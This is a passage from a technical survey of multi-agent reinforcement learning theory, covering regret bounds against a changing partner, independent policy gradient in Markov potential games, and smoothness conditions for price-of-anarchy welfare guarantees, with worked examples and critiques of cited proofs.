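of the optimum by playing π₁⋆. The paper's proposition is more general and has two free parameters that allow a larger λ in exchange for a larger μ. Over all their values, λ/(1+μ) is highest when μ = 0, which gives the formula above.

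The guarantee weakens quickly as the partner's influence grows. Suppose the mixing time is 10, the optimal average reward is 0.5, and the partner can redirect at most 1% of the probability in any state, so I₂ = 0.01 and Δ₂ = 2. The guaranteed share is then about 58%, because a small disturbance can affect rewards for around ten steps. Once I₂ reaches 0.024, the formula guarantees nothing, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

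### Learning separately in each state

The learning algorithm builds on work by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, who handled changing rewards with fixed transitions. After each episode, agent 1 computes a Q-value for each state and action. This is the expected total by which future rewards exceed their long-run average if the agent takes that action in that state and then follows its current policy. Each state has its own no-regret algorithm, which uses these Q-values as the payoffs of the actions.

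The following identity connects regret in the individual states to regret in the whole process:

η(π₁, π₂ᵗ) − η(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ) = Σₛ dᵗ(s) Σₐ [π₁(s, a) − π₁ᵗ(s, a)] Qᵗ(s, a).

Here dᵗ(s) is the long-run share of time the agents would spend in state s if agent 1 used π₁ against the partner's current policy. If the partner cannot influence transitions, these weights are the same in every episode, so low regret in each state gives low regret overall. If the partner can influence transitions, the weights change, and a state might have a high weight in exactly the episodes when agent 1 does badly there, even though agent 1's regret in that state is low when all episodes count equally.

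The remedy is to use only recent episodes, over which the weights change little. In the simpler of two algorithms, agent 1 divides the episodes into segments of length Γ and restarts the learners at the start of each one. Within a segment, it uses an optimistic method like Optimistic Hedge.

Restarts can make agent 1's policy jump, and a human partner might react badly. The second algorithm avoids these jumps with a double recency bias. In every episode, agent 1 calculates what the optimistic method would recommend from the last 1, 2, …, Γ episodes, and plays the average of these Γ recommendations. This is like running Γ copies of the restarting algorithm with staggered starting times. Only one copy restarts in any episode, which changes the average by at most 2/Γ. The regret bound is twice that of ordinary restarts.

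Let ρ₂ be the largest change in the partner's policy between consecutive episodes. With learning rate Γ^(−1/4), the regret of both algorithms is of order

T Γ^(−3/4) + I₂ ρ₂ T Γ.

The first term comes from learning within segments. Each of the T/Γ segments contributes regret of order Γ^(1/4), the same power as in Syrgkanis and colleagues' bound for individual regret. The second term comes from the changing weights and grows with segment length. If the partner has no influence on transitions, agent 1 never needs to restart, and its regret with a slowly changing partner is of order T^(1/4), compared with √T for the original method.

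### Rates of convergence and a simpler strategy

Suppose ρ₂ is of order T^(−α). The two terms balance at Γ = T^(4α/7), and regret is then of order T^(1−3α/7). For α = 1, segment length and regret are both of order T^(4/7). Average regret then falls as T^(−3/7), which is about 0.02 for 10,000 episodes if we ignore constants.

At α = 7/4, the segment length reaches T, so agent 1 no longer discards anything, and regret is of order T^(1/4). Regret does not fall further for larger α, so the general rate is T^max(1−3α/7, 1/4). But a partner with α = 7/4 hardly changes, since its changes over all T episodes add up to at most order T^(−3/4).

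The constants are too large for these bounds to be useful at realistic values of T. They grow like the sixth power of the mixing time, and for a mixing time of 10 the paper's formulas multiply the first term by several billion.

Agent 1 can get a better bound under the same assumptions by playing a best response to the partner's previous policy, which it can compute with standard planning methods. Results in the paper imply that, for any fixed policy of agent 1, a change of ρ₂ in the partner's policy changes η by at most cρ₂, where c = 1 + I₂/(1 − e^(−1/ω)). Between episodes, agent 1's chosen policy can therefore lose at most cρ₂ in value, and any alternative can gain at most cρ₂. Agent 1 falls short of the best response to the partner's current policy by at most 2cρ₂, so

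R(T) ≤ 1 + 2cρ₂T,

where the 1 covers the first episode. For a mixing time of 10, 2c is at most about 23. The table compares the two strategies, leaving out constants.

| α | Total change in the partner's policy | Regret with double recency bias | Regret with a best response to the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | T^(1/2) | T^(11/14) | T^(1/2) |
| 1 | constant | T^(4/7) | constant |
| 7/4 | T^(−3/4) | T^(1/4) | constant |

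The first row describes, for example, a partner that uses Hedge with a learning rate of order 1/√T.

The double recency bias helps because it makes agent 1's policy change gradually. A best response, by contrast, can jump from one action to another after a tiny change in the partner's policy. If the partner reacts to such jumps, it may stop changing slowly, and then neither bound applies.

### Why abrupt changes are hard

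Radanovic and colleagues prove that some limit on the partner is necessary if agent 1 must compute its policies efficiently. Their argument concerns α = 0, where the partner's changes do not shrink as T grows, and relies on the difficulty of learning parities.

A parity function takes a string of n bits and returns whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd or even. In agnostic parity learning, a learner must predict labels almost as well as the best of the 2ⁿ parity functions, even if none of them fits the labels exactly. According to Radanovic and colleagues, the best known algorithm takes 2^O(n/log n) time. Researchers widely believe that even an easier version, in which the labels come from a parity function with random errors, is intractable.

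A decision process can represent this problem with two states per bit, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. Agent 1's policy determines which bits to count, and the partner's policy encodes the bits by determining where each choice leads. For the string 101, an agent that counts the first two positions moves to "odd", stays there because the second bit is 0, and ignores the third. Its prediction is therefore "odd", and the final reward depends on whether the label matches. The partner needs a new policy for each new string and label. Every parity function corresponds to a policy for agent 1, so an agent with low regret against all policies predicts nearly as well as the best parity function. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) uses a similar construction to show that it is hard to compute a best response to an opponent whose policy depends on the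 history of play.

Radanovic and colleagues start from an earlier theorem that reduces parity learning to choosing paths through a network whose edges and rewards change every round. They give the partner nine actions. One keeps the state unchanged and gives no reward, and the other eight encode where the edges lead and their rewards. In each state, the partner plays the first action with probability 1 − ρ₂ and uses the remaining probability to encode the current network. Its policy therefore changes little between episodes, even if the network changes completely.

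The waiting slows the agents and scales their average reward by a factor of order ρ₂. If ρ₂ does not depend on T, this factor is constant, so an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret would also learn parities efficiently. If ρ₂ shrinks with T, the argument no longer rules out sublinear regret.

The process constructed for this theorem lacks the mixing property that the regret bounds in the positive results assume, because two states several layers apart have no possible next state in common. The theorem therefore leaves open whether agent 1 could learn efficiently with an abruptly changing partner in processes that have the property.

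The difficulty is partly computational. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) obtains regret of order √T with arbitrarily changing transitions, under a uniform mixing condition. But its method is efficient only if agent 1 competes with a limited set of policies. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) gives a regret bound of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how adversarial the transitions are and can be as large as order T.

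### An unknown process and an unseen partner

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removed the two strongest information assumptions. Its agent 1 does not know the transition probabilities or rewards and never sees the partner's policy or actions, so it is an independent learner.

Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is for a single agent in a changing environment. It combines Q-learning with periodic restarts:

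1. At each restart, the agent sets every Q-value, which here estimates the total reward for the rest of the episode, to the highest total possible.
2. At each step, it takes the action with the highest Q-value.
3. After enough visits to a state and action, it replaces the Q-value with an estimate from recent visits plus a bonus for uncertainty, provided this lowers the value. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate.

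Actions that the agent has rarely tried keep high values, so it explores them. The restarts discard outdated experience.

Mao and colleagues measure dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each separate episode and not with one fixed policy. Let T now be the total number of steps, and let Δ be the total change in rewards and transition probabilities over all episodes. With S states and A actions, dynamic regret is of order

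S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve this by more than a factor of H^(1/3), apart from such factors. The agent needs to know Δ to choose how often to restart. A second version learns a suitable frequency by trial and error, which adds a term of order H^(3/4) T^(3/4).

To apply this to a team, Mao and colleagues treat the partner as part of the changing environment. They count the state-step pairs at which the partner's policy changes between consecutive episodes, and assume that the total is at most of order T^β for some β < 1. Then Δ is of order T^β, and agent 1's dynamic regret is of order T^((β+2)/3).

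The smoothness condition is the same as before, except that it uses the expected total reward for the rest of the episode, from every state and step, instead of the long-run average. This removes the need for a mixing assumption. The same proof shows that the team's average reward approaches at least λ/(1+μ) of the optimum. For β = 1/2, the error per step falls as T^(−1/6), so even ignoring constant factors, it takes 10¹² steps to reach an error of 1%.

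The substitution argument applies here too, but agent 1 cannot use it directly because it does not know π₁⋆. It may never be able to find π₁⋆ either, because it cannot observe the rewards of the joint optimum if its partner never plays its part. Low regret still secures the smoothness bound, which agent 1 could not get from planning in this setting.

The two papers' results cover different kinds of partner. Mao and colleagues allow abrupt changes if they are rare, but in Radanovic and colleagues' analysis, a single large jump makes ρ₂ large. A partner that uses Hedge adjusts its probabilities slightly in every episode, and Mao and colleagues count each adjustment as a full change. Their theorem for teams then does not apply, but the underlying regret bound still does, because Δ depends on the size of the changes.

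Neither result applies when both agents use the proposed algorithm. With the double recency bias, agent 1's own policy may change by order T^(−α/7) per episode, much more than the T^(−α) that the guarantee allows for its partner. RestartQ-UCB has the same problem. With a partner that makes order T^β changes, it restarts about T^((1+2β)/3) times, which is more than T^β for every β < 1. When all agents learn, a guarantee needs another source of stability, such as a potential function.

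## Independent policy gradient in smooth Markov potential games

In a Markov potential game, all agents can learn at the same time with the same simple rule, because their separate updates amount to one gradient ascent step on the potential function. Mao and colleagues used this property in their 2021 paper on decentralised learning (not the 2020 paper on RestartQ-UCB). They proved that independent learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, then added a smoothness condition to bound how good that equilibrium is.

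### Why separate gradient steps climb one function

Suppose each agent stores its policy as a table of probabilities, with one entry for each step, state and action. In every iteration, the agent computes the gradient of its own value with respect to its own entries and moves the table in that direction with step size η. It then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest table of valid probabilities.

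If all agents use the same η and update simultaneously, the new joint policy is exactly what one projected gradient step on the potential Φ would have produced:

1. While the other agents' policies are fixed, Vᵢ and Φ differ only by a constant. They therefore have the same gradient with respect to agent i's probabilities.
2. The squared distance between two joint policies is the sum of the agents' squared distances. The nearest valid joint policy therefore consists of each agent's nearest valid policy.

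No agent needs to know Φ.

The gradient of Φ is Lipschitz with constant L = 4NAH³, where N is the number of agents, A the largest number of actions any agent has, and H the number of steps. With η = 1/L, each iteration raises Φ by at least L/2 times the squared length of the change in policy. Since Φ cannot exceed its maximum Φₘₐₓ, the agents must eventually take a short step. A short step means they are close to a stationary point, where no small change to the policies raises Φ quickly.

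For most functions, a stationary point would not rule out a large gain from a large change. Here it does, because of a property called gradient domination. If πᵢ′ is agent i's best response to the others, then

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ D × max over π̄ᵢ of (π̄ᵢ − πᵢ) · ∇Vᵢ(π),

where the gradient is taken in agent i's own probabilities. The left-hand side is a sum of the improvements available in each state, weighted by how often the best response would visit that state. The gradient contains the same improvements, weighted by how often the current policy visits the state. D is the largest possible ratio between two such visiting probabilities and is known as the distribution mismatch coefficient. A stationary point with error ε is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium with error of order D√(SH) ε, where S is the number of states.

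With exact gradients, it follows that one of the first

32 N S A D² H⁴ Φₘₐₓ / ε²

joint policies is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain more than ε by deviating.

The weakness of this bound is that D can be infinite. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. The left room always gives a reward of 1, and the right room gives 10 for one action and nothing for another. If the agent always goes left, and its policy for the right room picks the worthless action, its gradient gives no information about the better action there. The agent is at a stationary point but far from a best response. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the agents reach every relevant state often enough by chance, whatever their policies.

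Convergence also depends on the starting point. In the earlier coordination table, each agent's gradient favours A only if the other agent chooses A with probability above 1/4. With small steps, the agents end at the inferior equilibrium (B, B) whenever their starting probabilities of choosing A sum to less than 1/2. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, this happens one time in eight.

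### Learning from sampled episodes

An independent learner cannot compute its exact gradient, since this depends on the other agents' policies. Mao and colleagues instead use a standard estimate called REINFORCE. After each episode, agent i computes

(its total reward) × Σₕ ∇ log πᵢ(aₕ | sₕ),

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. This requires only the states, the agent's own actions and its own rewards. The logarithm's gradient divides by the probability of the action taken, as in the bandit estimates described earlier, and on average the estimate equals the true gradient.

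To limit the noise from unlikely actions, each agent picks a uniformly random action with a small probability ε̃, so every action has probability at least ε̃/A. This keeps the variance below A²H⁴/ε̃, up to a factor of N for all agents together. But random actions move play away from the intended policy, so ε̃ must be of order ε, which makes the variance bound grow like 1/ε.

To reduce the noise further, each agent keeps a running direction d and updates it after every episode:

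d_new = g_new + (1 − a)(d_old − g_old).

Here g_new and g_old are gradient estimates for the agent's new and old policies, both computed from the latest episode, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. With a = 1, the agent uses only the latest estimate. With a smaller a, it keeps its old direction and corrects it for the change in policy. Much of the noise in g_new and g_old cancels because they come from the same episode. Unlike other variance reduction methods, this one doesn't require agents to coordinate so that they all freeze their policies while they collect a batch of episodes.

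Mao and colleagues prove that, within on the order of 1/ε^4.5 episodes, at least one joint policy reached during learning is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in expectation. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) gives 1/ε⁶ as the earlier rate for independent policy gradient. Mao and colleagues' bound is polynomial in N and A, while a central learner that tried every joint action would have to try a number exponential in N. The bound is still far from practical because it contains the factor H¹², which is 10¹² for ten-step episodes.

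The exponent 4.5 looks too low. The general method behind the theorem needs on the order of σℓ/ε³ samples, where σ² is the variance and ℓ measures how quickly the estimates change with the policy. The paper's constants make σ of order ε^(−1/2) and ℓ of order ε^(−3/2), which gives 1/ε⁵. An exponent of 4.5 corresponds to σ³/ε³ instead.

The proof also assumes that g_old is correct on average for the old policy, although the latest episode came from the new policies. A single agent could fix this by reweighting the episode by its relative probability under the old policy. With several agents, that probability also depends on the others' policies, which an independent learner cannot see. The earlier convergence result of Leonardos and colleagues does not use this device, so the problem affects how fast independent policy gradient converges more than whether it converges.

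The paper's best lower bound is of order H³SA/ε². It comes from a game in which only one agent has any choice to make, and Mao and colleagues expect the true difficulty of decentralised learning to be greater.

### Faster and more general convergence results

Much of the later work uses the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For policies that assign each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a score, this is equivalent to running Hedge in every state, with each action's advantage as its payoff. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* lists a rate of 1/ε² for this method, a later improvement to 1/ε, and a variant whose complexity grows sublinearly with the number of agents. According to *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*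 (Etesami, 2026), the 1/ε rate requires exact policy evaluation and a gap between the best and second-best actions.

The proven convergence rates are slower when agents learn from sampled rewards. Etesami reports that Dong and colleagues bounded the sum of the Nash gaps over T rounds by order T^(4/5), where the Nash gap is the most any agent could gain by deviating. The average gap therefore falls at least as fast as order T^(−1/5), so order 1/ε⁵ rounds are enough to bring it down to ε. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) shows that order 1/ε⁴ samples are enough, and it covers utilities more general than a sum of rewards, but it assumes that agents can use a simulator that can start from any state.

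Etesami's analysis avoids two common requirements. It does not involve the mismatch coefficient D, and in one version the agents learn along a single unbroken trajectory, each updating its policy only at the current state from one observed cost. In that version the average Nash gap falls as T^(−2/15), compared with T^(−1/4) if the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 takes about 32 million rounds at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. Both bounds also contain error terms that do not shrink with T, one of which depends on how strongly a single agent's action affects the transitions.

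*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* studies agents with a limited view of the state. It avoids exponential scaling with the number of agents by assuming that each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state.

All these results measure how close the agents are to some equilibrium. A faster rate would bring the agents in the coordination table to (B, B) sooner if they started on the wrong side of the line p + q = 1/2.

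### A smoothness condition for each agent

To say something about the quality of the equilibrium, Mao and colleagues consider a joint policy π⋆ that maximises the potential. Let Vᵢ⋆ be agent i's value under π⋆. They call a Markov potential game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every joint policy π, every agent i and every starting state,

Vᵢ(πᵢ⋆, π₋ᵢ) ≥ λ Vᵢ⋆ − μ Vᵢ(π),

with λ ≥ 0 and μ between 0 and 1. The welfare theorem then takes two lines. Let πᵗ be the approximate equilibrium that the convergence theorem provides. Then

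E[Vᵢ(πᵗ)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(πᵢ⋆, π₋ᵢᵗ)] − ε ≥ λ Vᵢ⋆ − μ E[Vᵢ(πᵗ)] − ε,

and collecting the terms in Vᵢ(πᵗ) gives

E[Vᵢ(πᵗ)] ≥ λ/(1+μ) × Vᵢ⋆ − ε/(1+μ).

This improves on the results of the previous section because all agents run the same algorithm and none has to assume that the others change slowly.

The paper's appendix says that the agents can "find the best Nash equilibrium" in such games, though the main text qualifies this with "nearly". The theorem supports either claim only if λ/(1+μ) is close to 1. Its proof uses only the fact that πᵗ is an approximate equilibrium, so the same bound holds for the worst equilibrium as for the best, and nothing in the proof suggests that gradient steps favour good equilibria. If λ/(1+μ) were exactly 1, every equilibrium would give each agent at least as much as π⋆ does, so there would be no bad equilibrium to avoid.

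The guarantee also applies to some joint policy reached during training, not necessarily the last. The agents cannot easily tell which one, because none of them can observe the Nash gap. However, the proof bounds an average over all iterations, so the agents could agree in advance to stop at a random iteration. The guarantee would then hold on average over runs, although individual runs could do worse.

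The comparison with π⋆ is a further limitation outside team games. In a team game π⋆ is optimal for the team, but in other games the potential maximiser may have low welfare, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Then π⋆ is mutual defection, so Vᵢ⋆ = 1. A player who defects always gets at least 1, so the condition holds with λ = 1 and μ as close to 0 as we like. The theorem therefore guarantees almost 100% of Vᵢ⋆, which is only a third of what each player would get from mutual cooperation.

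Roughgarden's condition adds up the players' payoffs, whereas this one must hold for every agent separately. Adding the separate inequalities gives a summed inequality for the same π⋆, but the summed inequality does not imply the separate ones. In the covering game, welfare is a potential because each agent's payoff is its marginal contribution. At the equilibrium (x, nothing), agent 2 earns 0 and would still earn 0 by switching to its optimal action x. Its inequality therefore becomes 0 ≥ λ, so the guaranteed share is zero. The summed condition guarantees 1/2, because agent 1's payoff makes up for agent 2's.

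The separate condition is strong. By the substitution argument from the previous section, it requires each agent to secure the share λ/(1+μ) by playing its part of π⋆, whatever the others do. In a team game, every member must be able to secure that share of the team's optimum alone. If two agents both receive a reward equal to the number of them doing useful work, each can secure 1 out of 2, so the share is 1/2. If they receive a reward only when both work, the share is zero.

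### A summed condition on values

Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, define smoothness for Markov games in a way that stays closer to Roughgarden. Their games continue forever with discount factor γ. With W(π) for welfare, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all joint policies π and π̄ and every starting state,

Σᵢ Vᵢ(π̄ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ λ W(π̄) − μ W(π).

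This is the one-shot definition with whole policies as strategies. It needs no potential, and π̄ can be the policy with the highest welfare.

Roughgarden's welfare bound for approximate equilibria carries over with the same formula, provided that

Vᵢ(π) ≥ (1 − ε) Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ′.

The definition printed in the paper has the factor 1 − ε on the other side of the inequality. No policy with positive values could satisfy that version, because an agent's allowed deviations include its current policy. The proof uses the direction given here.

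This result and a convergence theorem together give a better guarantee than Mao and colleagues state. If each agent's expected gain from deviating is at most ε, adding the gains up and applying the summed condition gives

E[W(πᵗ)] ≥ λ/(1+μ) × W⋆ − Nε/(1+μ),

where W⋆ is the highest possible welfare. The comparison is now with the true optimum, and the condition no longer has to hold for every agent separately. In the covering game, independent gradient learners would be guaranteed half of the optimal welfare, up to the error term. The same step works with exact gradients for one of Chen and colleagues' own algorithms. In that algorithm, all agents update simultaneously with a penalty on small action probabilities, and they reach an ε-approximate equilibrium within order 1/ε² updates.

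### How many policies can be bad

Chen and colleagues also bound welfare before the agents reach an equilibrium. At each step of the process they study, every agent works out its best response to the current policies, but only the agent with the most to gain switches. They assume that the potential is positive and never exceeds welfare.

Fix a tolerance σ > 0 and call a joint policy bad if its welfare is below

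λ / ((1+μ)(1+σ)) × W⋆.

The smoothness inequality implies that, at a bad policy, if each agent switched alone to its part of the optimum, the agents' gains would add up to more than σ(1+μ)W(π). At least one agent would therefore gain more than σ(1+μ)W(π)/N. The agent that switches gains at least as much, and the potential rises by exactly its gain. Since Φ ≤ W, the potential grows by a factor of at least 1 + σ(1+μ)/N at each bad policy.

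The potential never falls and cannot exceed Φₘₐₓ, so the number of bad policies is at most

ln(Φₘₐₓ/Φ₀) / ln(1 + σ(1+μ)/N),

where Φ₀ is the initial potential. With five agents, λ = μ = 1, σ = 0.1 and Φₘₐₓ/Φ₀ = 100, at most 117 policies have welfare below 45% of the optimum. They need not be the first 117, because welfare can fall while the potential rises.

The paper states a sharper bound by arguing that good policies also make the potential grow by a fixed factor, at least 1/(1 − ε), until the process stops. This argument assumes that the switching agent's gain equals the gain in total welfare, which is not true in general. For example, an agent that doubles its value from 0.01 to 0.02 raises a potential of 1 by only 1%, and other agents may lose. The argument works in team games with the common value as the potential. The simpler count above does not depend on this argument.

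Someone has to compare the agents' gains and tell all but one of them to discard their updates, so this process is not independent learning. To approximate the best responses, each agent runs K natural gradient steps while the others keep their policies fixed. The theory requires K ≥ 4/((1−γ)²ε), which is at least 1,600 steps for γ = 0.95 and ε = 1. Chen and colleagues assume exact gradients throughout. They leave learning from samples and welfare bounds for other learning dynamics to future work.

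### Experiments

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithms on a coordination game with 2, 3 and 5 agents. Each agent has a local state, 0 or 1, and chooses action 0 or 1. The action moves the agent to the local state with the same number with probability 0.9 and to the other state with probability 0.1. All agents receive the same reward, which is 3 when they are all in state 0, 2 when they are all in state 1, and 0 or 1 when they are divided almost evenly. With five agents, a majority of four counts as full agreement.

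They compared three methods:

- ordinary policy gradient;
- natural policy gradient, with all agents updating at once;
- the one-agent-at-a-time version covered by the theorem, with K between 1 and 50.

Chen and colleagues ran each method from 10 random starting points, with and without a penalty on small probabilities. They also trained neural network policies from 20 starting points, using ordinary gradients and the Adam optimiser. For each regularised method, they reported the penalty strength that gave the best welfare ratio.

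Natural policy gradient with simultaneous updates was fastest and reached the highest ratio of welfare to the optimum. The one-at-a-time version came second and ordinary policy gradient last. Neural networks did better than ordinary policy gradient with tables, but with five agents even the best network stayed well below natural policy gradient. The paper plots the ratios and describes their order, but it reports no numerical values to compare with a smoothness bound.

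The experiments do not test the smoothness theorem, because Chen and colleagues did not establish that the game is smooth for any useful λ and μ. The game does have a bad equilibrium in which all agents always choose action 1, because no agent can move the group to state 0 alone. We calculate that, from a uniformly random start, this equilibrium has about 68% of the optimal welfare with two agents, 77% with three and 70% with five. A run that settled there would have a Nash gap of zero, so the loss would show only in the ratio, which would be around 0.7.

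Mao and colleagues simulated their algorithm on a one-state team game from Claus and Boutilier and on two Markov games, with 20 runs each. The algorithm often found the best equilibrium, though they note that their theory does not guarantee this in general.

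## When smoothness can be checked from the rewards of single steps

A smoothness condition on values is hard to check because it compares every joint policy with every other. In the five-agent coordination game of Chen and colleagues, each agent chooses between two actions in each of 32 joint states. Each agent therefore has 2³² deterministic policies, which combine into about 10⁴⁸ joint policies. Testing the inequality would require computing the values of all of them. The rewards of single steps are far easier to inspect, since the same game has only 32 joint states and 32 joint actions. But a condition on these rewards is useful only if it implies a welfare bound for the whole game.

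### Separate conditions on rewards and transitions

Chen and colleagues propose one condition on the rewards and one on the transitions, which together make a Markov game smooth. Let W(π; s) be the agents' total stage reward in state s under the joint policy π. The reward condition is that, for every state and every two joint policies π and π̄,

λ W(π̄; s) ≤ Σᵢ rᵢ(π̄ᵢ, π₋ᵢ; s) ≤ μ W(π; s).

The first inequality resembles the usual smoothness condition, but without the term that subtracts current welfare. The second has no counterpart in the one-shot definition, and it is very restrictive. Leaving out the middle expression gives

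W(π; s) ≥ (λ/μ) W(π̄; s).

Since π̄ can be the best policy for that state, every joint policy, equilibrium or not, must earn at least λ/μ of the best possible stage reward in every state. The coordination table fails this test for any λ above zero, because miscoordinated agents earn nothing. The covering game fails too. When both agents cover x and the comparison is (x, nothing), the lone switches earn 0 in total while the payoffs at (x, nothing) add up to 1, so λ must be 0. The one-shot definition allows a positive λ for this pair because it subtracts μ times the current welfare.

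The transition condition concerns how often play visits each state. Let M(π) be the matrix whose entries are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state from each starting state. Multiplying M(π) by the stage rewards gives the values. The condition is that, for every agent i and every vector r of real numbers,

M(π̄ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) r ≥ κ M(π̄) r − ν M(π) r.

As printed, this allows negative entries in r. We can therefore apply it to both r and −r, which turns the inequality into an equality:

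M(π̄ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = κ M(π̄) − ν M(π).

Hardly any game satisfies this equality:

1. Every row of M sums to 1/(1−γ), so κ = 1 + ν.
2. Let π̄ differ from π only in agent i's policy. The lone switch then produces π̄ itself, and the equality reduces to ν M(π̄) = ν M(π). If ν is not zero, no agent can change the visits by switching alone, and so no sequence of such switches can change them either.
3. If ν is zero, then κ = 1 and M(π̄ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = M(π̄), so the visits depend only on agent i's policy. This holds for every agent i, which is impossible with two or more agents unless the visits depend on nobody's policy.

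The printed condition therefore covers only games in which the agents have no influence on the state.

If the rewards are non-negative, the proof needs the condition only for non-negative vectors. The condition then means that, after one agent alone switches policy, the visit frequency of each state is at least κ times its frequency under π̄ minus ν times its frequency under π. The Markov game is then (κλ, μν)-smooth, with a bound of κλ/(1+μν).

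This version allows the agents some influence over the next state. For example, suppose there are two states, and each has a probability between 40% and 60% of being the next state, whatever the agents do. Then κ = 2/3 and ν = 0 satisfy the condition, and every equilibrium has at least 2λ/3 of the optimal welfare. However, the same assumptions guarantee that every joint policy has at least 2λ/(3μ) of the optimal welfare, so the guarantee for equilibria is only μ times as large.

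The condition still fails if the agents can reach some state only together. Both π and a lone switch might never visit that state, so κ has to be zero. This rules out many simple games, including ones where each agent walks to a place it chooses. If both agents are at x and the comparison policy sends both to y, a lone switch never produces the joint state (y, y).

### Agents that control only their own states

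In *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study games of this last kind. They assume that each agent has its own local state, such as a robot's position, and that its next local state depends only on its current one and its own action. The agents' starting states are independent, and their policies are local, meaning that each agent chooses its action based only on its own state. The agents affect one another only through their rewards, which may depend on everyone's states and actions.

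Their smoothness condition applies the generalised smoothness of Chandan and colleagues to each step, with an agent's state and action together in the role of its strategy. Let v(s, a) be the welfare of a single step. For all joint states and actions (s, a) and (s⋆, a⋆), the condition requires

Σᵢ rᵢ(sᵢ⋆, aᵢ⋆; s₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + v(s, a) ≥ λ v(s⋆, a⋆) − μ v(s, a).

In the first term, agent i alone moves to its state and action in (s⋆, a⋆) while the others stay where they are. No value functions appear. The theorem says that every equilibrium then has at least λ/(1+μ) of the welfare of π⋆, the best joint policy made up of local policies. Its proof compares two independent plays of the game:

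1. In the first play, all agents follow an equilibrium π, which produces states and actions (s, a) at each step. In the second, all follow π⋆, which produces (s⋆, a⋆).
2. Suppose agent i alone switches to πᵢ⋆. Its path through its own states is then distributed as in the second play. The others' paths are distributed as in the first play, since nothing agent i does affects them. We can therefore calculate Vᵢ(πᵢ⋆, π₋ᵢ) by combining agent i's path from the second play with everyone else's paths from the first.
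3. The smoothness inequality applies to exactly these combinations. Adding it up over the steps and taking expectations gives Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ⋆, π₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Vᵢ(π) + W(π) ≥ λ W(π⋆) − μ W(π).
4. At an equilibrium, the first sum is no larger than the second, so W(π) ≥ λ/(1+μ) × W(π⋆).

If the agents' possible gains from deviating add up to at most ε, the bound falls by at most ε/(1+μ).

Zhang and colleagues leave coarse correlated equilibria to future work, but their proof extends to them easily. Its first three steps hold for any local joint policy π, so we can apply them to each episode and average the results. If the agents choose local policies before each episode and have low regret against fixed local policies, their average welfare approaches λ/(1+μ) of the optimum, as in the extension theorem for one-shot games.

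Step 2 fails in general Markov games. If agent i's actions affect the others' states, its switch sends the others along different paths, and the first play no longer shows where they would be. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) describes the same obstacle to carrying no-regret results over from one-shot games: a deviation changes future states as well as immediate losses. Local policies are needed for the same reason. If agent 2 could see agent 1 and left a site whenever agent 1 arrived, a switch by agent 1 would change agent 2's path even though their movements are physically independent.

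A game with a shared state can have a very inefficient equilibrium even when its stage rewards are smooth. In the first step of a two-step example, each of two agents either rests, for a reward of 0.01, or works, for a reward of 0. If both work, the second step takes place in a good state, where each agent receives 1 whatever they do. Otherwise it takes place in a bad state, where each receives 0. In every state, an agent's stage reward depends at most on its own action, so the stage rewards are smooth with λ = 1 and μ = 0, the best possible parameters. But both agents resting is an equilibrium, because an agent that works alone gives up 0.01 and gains nothing. Welfare is then 0.02, compared with 2 if both work, so the price of anarchy is at most 1%.

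Assuming local policies also weakens the benchmark. Agents that can see one another might divide up the sites better than any local policy could, and W(π⋆) does not include that possible gain.

### Why the price of anarchy of each step is not enough

Computing the price of anarchy of each step is not a substitute for smoothness, even when agents move independently, as a counterexample by Zhang and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose A or B in the first step. An agent that chooses A goes to state X and stays there, and one that chooses B goes to state Y and stays there. Both agents receive the same rewards, which depend only on their states.

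| First choices | Reward in step 2 | Reward in step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If step 2 were a separate game, its worst equilibrium would have both agents choosing between X and Y at random with equal probability. They would earn 1 on average out of a possible 2, a ratio of 1/2. In step 3, Y is always better than X, so the only equilibrium is the optimum and the ratio is 1.

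In the whole game, the agents make one choice for both steps. If the other agent chooses A with probability p, then A gives an expected reward of 2p + (1 − p) and B gives p + 4(1 − p). These are equal at p = 3/4, where both are 7/4. This mixed equilibrium achieves 7/16 of the optimal reward of 4, a lower ratio than in either step.

The agents earn 5/4 in step 2 of this equilibrium and 1/2 in step 3. The loss in step 3 is possible because the price of anarchy of that step covers only the step's own equilibria. Here the agents are at X with probability 3/4, although nobody would choose X for step 3 alone.

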